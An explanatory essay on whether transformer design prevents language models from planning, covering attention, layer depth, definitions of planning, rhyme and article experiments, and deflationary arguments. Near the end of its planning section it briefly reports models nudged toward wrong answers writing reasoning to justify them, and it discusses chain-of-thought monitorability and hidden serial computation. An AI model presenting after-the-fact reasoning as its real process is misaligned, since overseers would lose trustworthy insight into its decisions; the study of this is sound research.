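# Does the architecture of transformers limit what language models can plan?

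## How a transformer produces text, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Nearly all current ones use the transformer, a network design from 2017. They produce text one word or part of a word at a time, using a fixed stack of processing layers to compute each piece. Some researchers infer from this that such models cannot plan, in the everyday sense of letting a later goal shape what one does now. Others answer that training can build planning mechanisms inside the network even though it produces text piece by piece.

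Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, is the best-known sceptic. In an interview with Shaastra, *The future of AI is not LLMs*, he described present-day AI as "computation with a fixed number of layers". He contrasted it with a system that has a world model, a component that predicts the state an action would produce. Such a system could try out sequences of actions internally and check where each one leads, which is what LeCun means by planning. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes him as saying that reasoning is a kind of search and that language models do not search: "They just produce an answer, a token."

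Some of the best-known evidence that transformers can plan ahead comes from *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its researchers set out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse without looking ahead. They found instead that candidate rhyme words were active inside the network before the second line of a couplet began, and that when they suppressed one of these words, the model wrote a line with a different ending. The finding covers one model and one kind of text, and Anthropic adds that even on short prompts its method captures only a fraction of the computation.

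Neither camp disputes the machinery. Much of the argument turns on details of it that the phrase "predicts the next word" leaves out.

### One sentence through the network

Suppose a model must continue the text "Fido is a", an example from nostalgebraist's *information flow in transformers*, a blog post for non-specialists. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary and can be whole words or fragments. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", and that GPT-3 handles "940" as one token but "941" as two. For simplicity, let "Fido", "is" and "a" be one token each, at positions 1, 2 and 3.

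The network converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can run to several thousand entries in a large model. The vectors then pass through the layers. A small transformer has around 10 layers and a very large one 100 or more, by nostalgebraist's estimate. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in material from other positions, and a feedforward part, which works on each position alone. Both parts add their results to the incoming vector rather than replacing it, so each position has one running activation vector that accumulates results from layer to layer.

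Positions exchange information only through attention. In each layer, every position computes three vectors from its activation vector: a query, a key and a value. At position 3, for example, the network compares the query with the keys at positions 1, 2 and 3, turns the scores into shares that sum to one, and adds to position 3 the average of the three values weighted by those shares. In general, position t gives position s a share proportional to exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d), where q is the query, k is the key and d is the number of entries in each. Because s runs only up to t, no position can draw on a later one. Real models make many such comparisons in parallel in each layer.

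In the example, if we looked only at the token "a", almost any noun or adjective could come next. Attention lets position 3 take in information from position 1, so the activation vector at position 3 can reflect that the text is about someone named Fido.

After the last layer, the network converts the activation vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The computation from input tokens to these probabilities is called a forward pass. A separate sampling step then picks a token, either the most likely one or a random one drawn according to the probabilities. If the text is "Fido is a" and this step picks "dog", the software adds "dog" to the text and runs the network again to get probabilities for the next token. In token-by-token generation, also called autoregressive generation, this cycle repeats until the sampling step picks a token that marks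 the end.

### What carries over from one token to the next

The second run reuses much of the work done in the first. When the network processes "dog" at position 4, its attention parts need the keys and values of positions 1 to 3 in every layer. Those cannot have changed, because no position draws on later ones, so the software stores them in what engineers call the KV cache and reuses them. The cache only saves computation. As nostalgebraist points out, the software could discard the contents after each token and recompute them from the text. The cache therefore holds no information that the text does not already determine.

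What limits the use of that work is the route by which later positions can reach it. Picture a grid. The columns are the positions, with "Fido" on the left and "dog" on the right. The rows are the layers, with layer 1 at the bottom and, in a toy model, layer 4 at the top. Each cell holds the activation vector at one position after one layer. Write h(t, n) for the cell at position t and layer n. Then

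h(t, n) = Fₙ( h(1, n−1), h(2, n−1), …, h(t, n−1) ),

where Fₙ is the computation that layer n performs and row 0 holds the vectors for the tokens themselves. A cell depends only on the row directly beneath it, in its own column and the columns to its left. Repeating the rule from row to row gives the picture that Chalnev (2023) draws: the cells below and to the left can influence a given cell, and that cell can influence those above and to the right. No path leads down.

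If layer 2 at "a" computes that an animal noun should follow, layers 3 and 4 at "dog" can use that result, but layers 1 and 2 cannot. No layer at "dog" can use what layer 4 computes at "a". Intermediate results therefore remain available after the model emits a token, and a plan formed at one position could in principle guide later positions. But each transfer to a later position uses up a layer, so a chain of transfers cannot be longer than the number of layers. nostalgebraist describes this as a trade-off in which a later position can use lightly processed results early, with many layers left to work on them, or heavily processed results late, with few layers left.

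The emitted token is the only route from the top layer back to the bottom. The top of the "a" column yields probabilities, sampling picks "dog", and "dog" enters at row 0 of the next column, where every layer can use it. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, whereas an activation vector contains thousands of numbers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue for reading models' written reasoning on the grounds that a long enough series of dependent steps in a transformer has to pass through text at some point. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use the same observation to define opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can carry out between two readable outputs.

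The restriction speeds up training, though it looks wasteful during generation, when the heavily processed results are already in memory. In training, the whole text exists in advance. Because each row needs only the row beneath, the hardware can compute a whole row at once, for every position in the text. If layer 1 at "is" could read layer 4 at "Fido", the network would have to finish one column before it started the next. Older recurrent networks had to work through the words in order because they pass a state from each word to the next. Millière and Buckner count the transformer's parallelism among its main advantages.

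All of this describes ordinary transformers, which since September 2026 have had to be distinguished from models with recurrent depth, which run some of their layers several times before emitting a token. Fortune (2026), following a report in The Information, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, thinks this highly likely but stresses that OpenAI has not confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an openly available example, sends its vectors through the same 22 layers twice, which gives the grid 44 rows. As long as each pass keeps its own keys and values, as Raschka reports that Nanbeige's do, the grid still has no path down.

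### Four facts that go by the name of architecture

In claims that the architecture of language models prevents planning, "architecture" can mean the order in which the model emits text, the number of layers, the training objective, or the system around the model. Engineers can change any one of these while leaving others unchanged, so an argument about one does not carry over to the rest.

The order of output is the most visible feature of how a transformer produces text. A token-by-token model commits to "a" before it has emitted "dog", and it cannot go back. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) observes that such models still routinely produce text with long-range structure, and looks for where in the forward pass they hold information about later words. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, a text-diffusion model, instead revises a whole stretch of text over a number of steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*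 (2026) compares its opaque serial depth, the amount of sequential computation a model can do without readable intermediate results, with that of Gemma 4 26B A4B, which emits tokens in sequence. The estimated upper bound for DiffusionGemma is only 1.1 times as large if its intermediate drafts count as readable. Otherwise, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, usually 12 to 16 and at most 48. A different order of output therefore does not by itself give a model much more room for hidden computation.

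The number of layers determines how much sequential processing goes into each token. An ordinary transformer uses the same layers for easy and hard tokens. This property is called bounded depth, and theorists have proved a number of results about it. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Thinking into the Future* that it may be a limitation, since some tokens may need more computation than one forward pass provides. Their method still produces tokens in the usual order, but at selected positions the model feeds its own hidden states back in for several steps before producing the next token. Training compares those steps with the tokens that actually follow. The modified models did substantially better than the baselines on mazes, Sudoku and a logical reasoning task.

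The training objective guides how the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes, are set, and is strictly speaking separate from the architecture. In next-token training, also called teacher forcing, the network receives existing text and predicts each token from the true tokens before it. Given "Fido is a dog", it predicts "is" after "Fido", "a" after "Fido is", and "dog" after "Fido is a", all in parallel. Training adjusts the weights to lower the sum of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to each token that really came next. The network's own guesses never enter the input, so even if it favoured "cat" over "dog", it would predict any further token from text beginning "Fido is a dog".

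Training shapes the processing at each position to help predict later tokens as well as the next one. The error at "dog" also changes how the network processes "Fido", because position 3 read from position 1. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) remark in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that training constantly pushes the middle layers of a transformer towards representations that are useful later in the sequence. Training can therefore push a model towards planning, though how far it does so is a separate question.

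Developers also train the same network with other objectives. Reasoning models, which learn to write out long deliberations before they answer, go through a further phase of reinforcement learning that rewards good final answers. The training objective still belongs in the debate about architecture, mainly because what a model computes also depends on its weights, which are set by training. Anyone who argues from the design of language models to what they do therefore needs a premise about training, stated or not. Writers also blur the distinction between architecture and objective by using "autoregressive" both for models that emit one token at a time and for models that learned by predicting the next token.

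The surrounding system includes whatever turns single forward passes into finished work. Its most important part is chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that the model writes out as tokens before its answer. The model generates this reasoning token by token, like any other text, and each written step goes back in at the bottom of the grid, where all layers can use it. Korbak and colleagues liken the text to a working memory. LeCun, in Gamble's account, regards chain of thought as a very inefficient workaround. Developers also connect models to tools such as search engines and code interpreters, and to files where the models can keep notes.

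The question depends on what one counts as part of the system. Sheffield and colleagues include an agent's stored memories in the AI system, and even a group of agents that send each other messages, but exclude the computer that a model operates through tool calls. Experimenters who want to study the network alone have to remove outside aids such as chain of thought. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), which examines whether models can discover planning strategies that they carry out internally, set the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 to "none" so that the model had to solve the task in a single forward pass. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise says it is unclear how far transformers organise their computation over long horizons without such aids. A model that fails under those conditions might still succeed when it can write out intermediate steps.

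The distinction between expressivity and learnability applies to all four kinds of fact. Expressivity is what a model with a given architecture could compute with some setting of its weights. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, for example, each layer extends the set of points in a network of connections that the model has found to be reachable, so the number of points it can search grows exponentially with the number of layers. Learnability is what training on given data with a given objective leads the model to compute. In the same experiments, the task became harder to learn as the networks grew, and making the models larger did not help.

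Researchers have to examine a particular trained model to find out what it does when it writes the second line of a couplet, because this can't be inferred from either notion.

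## What counts as planning

Much of the dispute over whether language models plan comes from different uses of the word "planning". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give models the text "Someone who handles financial records is" to continue. A model that writes "an accountant" has picked the right article for a noun it had not yet written, and some researchers count that as a small piece of planning. By LeCun's standard, the model has not planned unless it also compared alternatives, so the two sides could agree on every fact about the network and still disagree about whether it planned.

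Four cases show how the definitions differ: a table that stores the best move for every chess position, a program that finds a route on a road map, a speaker who says "an" before "accountant", and a language model that writes out a plan and then follows it.

### Sequences, search and policies

In classical AI planning, a problem consists of possible states, available actions, a start state s₀, a goal, and a rule T, where T(s, a) is the state that results from action a in state s. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ that leads from the start to the goal:

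s₁ = T(s₀, a₁), s₂ = T(s₁, a₂), …, sₙ = T(sₙ₋₁, aₙ), where sₙ satisfies the goal.

For the route-finder, the states are junctions, the actions are the roads that leave them, and the goal is the destination. The definition specifies what a plan is but not how a system has to find one. A program that stored a route for every pair of towns would return the same routes as one that computed them.

Look-ahead search is one way of finding plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) concentrates on planning at the moment of decision, when an agent chooses its next action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of later ones. One of its examples is MuZero, a game-playing program that has a model of its environment and runs a tree search on it. In the simplest version, the program uses T to work out where several sequences of actions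 lead, gives each final state a value V(sₙ), and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest value. Look-ahead search helps most when mistakes show up late. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player notices.

Bush and colleagues study an agent that has no explicit model of its environment, so they loosen the definition. On their account, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under the influence of those plans. The agent can make the predictions in any way.

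A policy is a function π from states to actions, a = π(s). A program that searches implements such a function, but so does one that chooses an action without predicting where the alternatives lead, much as an experienced driver takes the correct turn home out of habit. If planning only means acting as well as a planner would, the second kind of program also plans if it is good enough. Bush and colleagues did not treat good performance as sufficient. Their Sokoban agent is of a type that outperforms MuZero at the puzzle and improves with extra computing time, but they still considered whether "complex learned heuristics" might explain its play, and they examined the network before concluding that it plans.

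### Block's look-up machine

The best-known argument that good behaviour does not settle such questions is about intelligence in general. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) attacked the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever someone says. Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that a person could type within an hour and in which one party always responds sensibly. When an interrogator types a sentence, A, a machine using this list picks at random a conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence, and so on. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers.

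The chess table lists a perfect move for every position, and looking one up involves no comparison with other moves. The whole table amounts to a complete plan for the game, since it includes an answer to every reply the opponent could make, but its makers did the planning when they filled it in.

Critics can object that this merely gives the word a new meaning. Block answers the same objection about "intelligent" with a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. We stop admiring his brilliant play when we learn how he does it, but we don't feel that anyone has changed the meaning of "intelligent".

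Another problem is the machine's size. Block roughly estimates that an hour of conversation would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute a claim about what intelligence is. Someone might amend the definition to require sensible responses without exponential growth in search. Block regards this as a concession, because the amended definition also refers to what happens inside the machine.

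Block's conclusion remains contested. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than in its internal processes. Anyone who wants to define planning by behaviour can make a similar argument. The chess table would fail as soon as someone changed the rules, and that failure is a difference in behaviour. Block could respond by adding a table for every possible set of rules, but the behavioural definition can still draw on more evidence than a record of good moves.

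### A later word that shapes earlier ones

People also plan more modestly when they speak. A speaker who says "an" normally has at least the first sound of the next word ready, but need not have compared several sentences to choose it. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) cite research on how speakers prepare words before saying them, and point out that people do this even though their general planning abilities are limited. They suggest that language models could plausibly manage simple planning of the same kind.

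Hanna and Ameisen turn this modest notion into a test for language models. They define latent planning, which a model carries out in its activations without writing it out, by two conditions. Given an input of n tokens, the model must have an internal representation of a token or concept t that

1. causes the model to produce t at some position n + k, with k > 1 (forward planning), and
2. causes the model to produce a context that licenses t (backward planning).

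The next token has position n + 1, so requiring k > 1 means that at least one token comes before t. A context licenses t if it makes t a suitable continuation. In the example, the model must have a representation of "accountant" once it has read "is". That representation must cause the model to write "an" rather than "a" as the next token, and "accountant" as the one after.

The second condition connects the definition to planning in the ordinary sense, because it requires the model to take a step on the basis of something it will write later. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate this with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and if removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" later, the first condition is met. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was called, so the representation of "Austin" probably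 doesn't help produce "is".

A possible objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word, so choosing the article involves no step towards a goal. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models show the same pattern in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where the number determines the verb. A model is much less likely to store "is 1" as a unit.

Maar and colleagues also divide planning into two stages, but they apply the causal requirement only to *successful* planning. In forward planning, the model creates representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later goal token. These properties can be fairly general, such as rhyming in "-ight". In backward planning, the model uses those representations to generate the tokens before the goal. Planning is successful only if the representations help cause the goal token and the intermediate tokens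 make it more likely. The second condition amounts to P(g | c) > P(g | c′), where g is the goal, c is the intermediate text that the model wrote with g as its goal, and c′ is a comparable text that it wrote without that goal.

One test uses couplets to check whether the earlier words of a line lead toward its rhyme. In one couplet, the first line ends in "brick" and the model's second line is "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The test removes the first line and the word "trick", then has the model complete the second line again. The model's input no longer shows that the line has to rhyme. If the model still produces "trick" or a word that rhymes with it more often than it does after lines written for other rhymes, the remaining words of the second line must have been leading toward that rhyme.

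In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) say a feature shows planning if it meets two conditions. It must promote a future token, and suppressing it must make the model choose a different next token, change at least one token further along, and remove the future token from the output. If the feature matters only just before the model writes the future token, they call this improvisation. Their requirement is weaker than Hanna and Ameisen's in that the intermediate words only have to change and need not suit the goal, but stricter in that the very next token must change too. Nainani and colleagues do not claim that their definitions are exhaustive.

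Such differences affect the results. Maar and colleagues report planning in all 23 models they tested, including some with a billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets, using a different test of whether the intermediate words suit the rhyme. Both groups tested Qwen3 models, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the disagreement.

### Reading a future word from the activations

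Researchers often look for plans with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict something from a model's activations. Even if the probe can predict which word the model will write several tokens later, the model may not have planned that word. Hanna and Ameisen give the counterexample of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. From the activations at "6", a probe could probably predict that "12" will come three numbers later, because the sequence follows a regular rule. But the model only has to add two to the latest number each time, so it need not represent "12" in order to write "8".

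The same would be true of the chess table if its makers added to each entry the moves they expected to follow. Anyone could then read the predicted course of the game from the entry, but erasing the extra moves would not change the move the table returns.

Hanna and Ameisen also gave models the first sentence of a story and had them write a second sentence introducing a new animal. For Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict which of four common animals would appear, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. They then replaced the activations at that token, in all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the second prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the original animal did not change. The activations at earlier positions stayed in place, so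 the experiment doesn't rule out that the model had already selected an animal at one of those positions. But it does show that the probe's success at the last token was poor evidence that the model used the information the probe found there. The generated sentences also showed no sign of preparation for a particular animal. One describes a "small, curious fox" entering a garage, but those adjectives would fit many other animals.

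*Where's the Plan?* uses separate terms for the two kinds of evidence. A position and layer contain a planning-compatible representation if a probe can read the later rhyme word there substantially better than at other positions. They are a causally active planning site if replacing the activation there with one from a text with a different rhyme substantially redirects the model towards that rhyme. A planning-compatible representation can occur without a causally active site, because attention may collect information about the rhyme at the end of a line even if no later computation uses it from there. In the experiments, probes found such information at the line break in several models, but swapping the activation there substantially changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B.

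Causal evidence can also be interpreted in more than one way. In most of the models, a swap at the last word of the first line also changed the rhyme. Maar and colleagues take similar effects as evidence that the model represents its planned rhyme at that word. *Where's the Plan?* describes the same models as conditioning on the word throughout the second line, which they could do without choosing a rhyme in advance. If an experimenter replaces "fright" with "fear", any competent rhymer will end the second line differently, whether it picks its rhyme early or at the last moment. To tell these apart, one has to look at the words before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues find that these words also change and lead up to the new rhyme, which is hard to explain by a last-minute choice.

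An intervention can also create an effect that does not occur in normal operation. *Where's the Plan?* leaves open whether Gemma-3-27B ordinarily uses the information at the line break or responds to it only when an experimenter inserts it there. Suppressing a representation tests whether the model needed it, but can damage the text so badly that the result is little use as evidence. Nainani and colleagues classify such cases as "can't say". They also use that label when the supposed goal already appears in the prompt, since the model may simply be attending to it.

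### The definitions applied to the four cases

The definitions from the language-model papers apply to the chess table and the route-finder only if we treat moves and turns as tokens, as we do in the verdicts below.

| Definition | Chess table | Route-finder | "An" before "accountant" | Written plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | Stores a plan, computes none | Yes | Only trivially | Yes, if the steps reach the goal |
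| Look-ahead search | No | Yes | No | Only if it compares alternatives |
| Acting as well as a planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it succeeds |
| Preparing later words, as in speech | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Latent planning, Hanna and Ameisen | No | Yes | Yes, if the noun drives the article | Not through the writing |
| Two-stage planning, Maar and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, implicit | Yes, explicit |
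| Planning feature, Nainani and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, if the noun drives the article | Can't say |
| Planning-compatible representation | Only if entries list later moves | Yes | Yes | Yes, trivially |
| Causally active planning site | No | Yes | Yes, if the noun drives the article | Yes, if the model follows the plan |

The route-finder passes every test. If the only way to the destination is over a bridge, the program works out that the route must cross it, and this determines the first turn as well as the later ones. The behavioural test is the only one the chess table passes without qualification, because none of the information it stores about later moves influences the current one.

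A speaker might choose "an" because of the noun they are about to say, or say "an" out of habit and then look for a noun that fits. The words would be the same either way. Only the definitions that require causal evidence exclude the second case.

Definitions of planning that concern hidden computation treat written plans differently from definitions that do not. Maar and colleagues call a plan explicit if it is part of the model's output and implicit if it exists only in the activations. A model can have both kinds at once. They cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models then wrote out reasoning that justified it. This reasoning looks like an explicit plan for reaching the answer, but the model may have chosen the answer first and written the reasoning to fit it.

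### The verbal question and the empirical one

Whether the choice of "an" counts as planning depends on how planning is defined. Two people who know exactly how the network produces the word could still disagree, and each could avoid confusion by stating a definition. Experiments can establish which computation produced "an" and in what other situations the same computation works.

Changing the situation can show whether a program searches for a plan or looks up a stored one. If the bridge closes, a program that searches an updated map will find another route, while one that only stores routes will keep sending drivers to the bridge. Changing how the knight moves would make much of the chess table wrong, but a search program could play on once given the new rule. A trained policy might do either, depending on what it learned to compute in training.

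A language model is far too small to contain Block's list of conversations, so it must have a more compact way of producing its answers. That alone does not show that it plans, because a compact system can be full of shortcuts that work on familiar cases and fail elsewhere. Block thought that a modest stock of stored conversations, combined with a set of tricks, might do about as well as most people in an hour's conversation.

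The evidence so far suggests that planning mechanisms in language models are task-specific. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that their models acquire these mechanisms piecemeal, so a model may plan for an article but not for a rhyme. Maar and colleagues found that the attention components that carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Evidence that a model plans for articles is therefore weak evidence that it plans for rhymes, and even weaker evidence that it could find a route across a map.

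## When facts about how a system is built settle what it can do

Anyone who concludes from the design of language models that they cannot plan relies on an argument of this form:

1. The system has property A.
2. Planning requires B.
3. A excludes B.
4. So the system cannot plan.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Premise 1 is secure if A is something nobody disputes, such as that the model has a fixed number of layers or produces one token at a time. Premise 2 depends on what we count as planning. LeCun, for instance, takes B to be a search through possible actions. The conclusion then depends on the claim that A excludes B, which critics often don't argue for. LeCun assumes it when he says that language models "just" produce a token.

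The model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" writes one token at a time. That fact concerns the order in which words leave the network. Hanna and Ameisen's requirement, that a representation of "accountant" cause the model to write "an", concerns what happens inside the network before the first word leaves it. To show that a model that writes one token at a time can't meet this requirement, a critic would have to show that it can't represent "accountant" before writing it, which the order of output doesn't establish.

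A critic could also argue that planning requires a more demanding ability, such as changing words one has already written. Token-by-token generation rules out that ability, but it is implausible that planning requires it, because chess players plan even though they cannot take back their moves. In general, it is easier to show that the architecture rules out a more demanding ability, but harder to show that planning requires it.

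### "Just" a next-token predictor

Millière and Buckner describe a common error that they call the Redescription Fallacy. A critic describes a system in low-level terms, such as statistical calculation, linear algebra or next-token prediction, and concludes from this description alone that the system lacks some cognitive capacity. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony, because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think, because it is a collection of neurons firing. Millière and Buckner instead ask whether such operations, organised in the right way, can carry out the process in question. They think that facts about architecture, training objective, size and training data often cannot settle this, and that researchers also need evidence about how trained models behave and what goes on inside them.

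In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) call the same mistake the "Just an X" fallacy. Their examples include Gary Marcus's description of language models as little more than "autocomplete on steroids". Even if a model is an autocomplete system, it may be other things too, just as Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not only that.

Cappelen and Dever also consider a critic who adds the premise that autocompletion fully explains everything the system does. They reply that nobody knows how to establish this, for language models or for brains. They also ask what "everything" covers. If it includes understanding questions, the critic has conceded that the model understands them. If it doesn't, the critic has assumed that the model doesn't understand them, which is the point in dispute.

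In a dispute about planning, a critic can avoid this dilemma by describing the behaviour in neutral terms. Both sides agree that the model wrote "an accountant". The critic can propose that it wrote "an" out of habit and then found a noun to fit, without assuming that models never plan. But unlike the label "autocompletion", this proposal specifies a mechanism, so experimenters can test it by suppressing the representation of "accountant" and checking whether the article changes.

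*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to argue against attributing minds to language models. One is to argue that a mental capacity is superfluous because something simpler already explains the behaviour. The other is to argue that a fact about the system rules the capacity out.

A superfluity argument works only if accepting the simpler explanation means rejecting the mental one, and the simpler explanation is the better of the two. Explaining an output as next-token prediction often doesn't rule out a mental explanation. A model that continues "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" predicts a token, but it can also be reasoning logically. Next-token prediction also isn't clearly the better explanation, because it fits any output and so can't be used to predict which tasks a model will fail. Grzankowski, Keeling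 and colleagues do allow exceptions. For example, models plausibly produce descriptions of conscious experience because their training text contains many of them, so we don't have to suppose that the models are conscious.

Exclusion arguments have the form of the numbered argument above, and they can fail at premise 2 or premise 3. Some people argue, for example, that language models cannot feel pain because they have no bodies. Language models do lack bodies, but researchers disagree about whether conscious experience requires one, so premise 2 is the weak point. Premise 3 is the weak point in a 2021 claim by Bender and colleagues, who introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots". They claimed that the text a language model generates is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind. But a network might learn to represent people's states of mind because this helps it predict what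 they write, or because human raters reward answers that suit them. Critics have to show that this does not happen, which is hard.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, give an example of how little the label "next-token predictor" explains. Suppose developers train one model to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, yet only the baseball model is good at naming who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s. To explain the difference, we have to look at what each model has learned about how words and sentences fit together. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the label with the gene's-eye view in biology, which tried to explain evolution by competition between genes alone and, they argue, left out the organisation of whole genomes and organisms. Similarly, a model assembles a paragraph by predicting the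 next token, but this doesn't explain the paragraph's structure.

They also argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started adapting it for children. They say WD-40 is still "just a water displacer", even though many people use it as a lubricant, because there is little evidence that the company ever improved it for that purpose. Language models resemble Play-Doh because developers first train them on text, then give them further training that rewards helpful answers.

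This argument has less bearing on planning than it might seem to. As Grzankowski, Downes and Forber acknowledge, WD-40 lubricates well whatever its makers designed it for. Whether a model plans likewise depends on what it can do, not on what it is for. A model optimised for planning trips might be bad at it, and one trained only to predict text might have learned to plan.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that a simple training objective does not imply a simple system. They call the habit of dismissing models as "just" something "Justaism". The same reasoning, they point out, would dismiss human beings as "just next-child producers", because evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success. They concede that the analogy is imperfect, and that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than a collection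 of online text. The analogy shows that a simple objective can produce a complicated system, but it gives no particular reason to expect that such a system will be able to plan.

The other form of Justaism that Hussain and colleagues describe is the view that a model is "just a machine". If cognition is by definition human, no machine has it, but they consider this definition unproductive. Researchers who study animals have found it useful to extend concepts such as emotion and self-awareness beyond humans. Hussain and colleagues have more sympathy for critics who only demand strong evidence, since people readily ascribe thought to very simple programs.

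These authors have very different views of language models themselves. Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues defend only the modest position that we may sometimes attribute beliefs and desires to models if we define these in undemanding ways. They are more cautious about consciousness and about rational deliberation, which is close to what LeCun means by planning. Hussain and colleagues make no positive case for or against cognition in language models, and Grzankowski, Downes and Forber set aside the question of whether models grasp meaning.

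They also disagree about evidence. Millière and Buckner think behaviour cannot settle the matter, because a model may have memorised the answers, so they look to experiments on the network's internals. Hussain and colleagues want the discussion to focus on observable behaviour and clear benchmarks. Cappelen and Dever start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and deny that studying a network's internal mechanisms can help us discover its mental states. If planning were a mental state in their sense, experiments that suppress rhyme words would not help us discover whether a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning avoids this difficulty because it requires only a representation with certain effects.

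### Levels of description

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, held that a full account of an information-processing system must answer questions at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A route-finder, for example, computes the shortest route between two towns. It could search a map or look up a stored route, and a computer chip or a clerk with a pencil could carry out either procedure.

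The phrase "next-token predictor" describes a language model at the computational level, as something that takes in text and returns probabilities. "Matrix multiplication" is much closer to the implementation level. The claim that a model plans belongs to the algorithmic level, because planning is a way of arriving at an output. A lookup table of chess moves and a search program differ at this level even when they choose the same moves. So "next-token predictor" and "matrix multiplication" can both be true of a model whether or not it plans.

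*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the overemphasis on next-token prediction "a confusion of levels". It argues that people are also predictors on the levels where AI is one, but they predict sense data instead of tokens.

A related idea is multiple realisability, the idea that physically different systems can carry out the same process. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made it prominent in the 1960s by arguing that creatures with very different nervous systems could all be in pain. The chip and the clerk are a simpler example. If planning is multiply realisable, a transformer doesn't need anything like a brain's planning areas, or a component labelled "search", in order to plan.

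None of this shows that any transformer does plan. A network has the same architecture before and after training, but before training its weights are random and it produces gibberish. Any planning mechanism in the trained network therefore depends on its weights, and the architecture alone can't show whether the mechanism exists.

The levels also constrain one another. If the clerk has time for only ten steps, a search that needs a thousand is impossible, however someone describes it. Facts about how a system is built can therefore rule out a particular algorithm, and sometimes every algorithm for a task.

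### What the perceptron theorems ruled out

Millière and Buckner accept that a system's design can rule out a process when there is evidence that systems of that design are inherently incapable of it. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave such evidence in the book *Perceptrons* (1969). The perceptrons they analysed are simple neural networks with a grid of input pixels, a layer of fixed detectors that each respond to some of the pixels, and a single output unit. The output unit multiplies each detector's value by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold θ.

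Suppose there are only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, which are 1 when on and 0 when off, and each detector sees only one of them. We want the perceptron to fire when exactly one pixel is on, a function called exclusive or. The weights w₁ and w₂ would then have to satisfy four conditions:

- 0 ≤ θ, so that it stays silent when both pixels are off;
- w₁ > θ, so that it fires when only x₁ is on;
- w₂ > θ, so that it fires when only x₂ is on;
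- w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, so that it stays silent when both are on.

Adding the two conditions for firing gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. Training cannot solve the problem, because no suitable weights exist.

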